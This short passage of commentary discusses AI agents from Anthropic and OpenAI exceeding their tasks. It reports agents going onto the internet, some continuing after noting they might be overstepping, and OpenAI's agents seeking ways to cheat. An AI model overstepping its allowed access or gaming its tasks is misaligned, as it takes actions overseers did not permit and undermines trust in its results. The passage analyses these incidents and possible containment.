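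Correcting a machine requires the most information about its aims, even if nobody thinks it deserves blame. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly said which systems they could attack. Clearer instructions would probably have done less to stop OpenAI's agents, some of which carried on after noting that they might be exceeding their task. OpenAI has to train its models not to cheat and to give up when a task is impossible instead. Cutting off internet access would have contained both companies' agents, but OpenAI's would still have been looking for a way to cheat.
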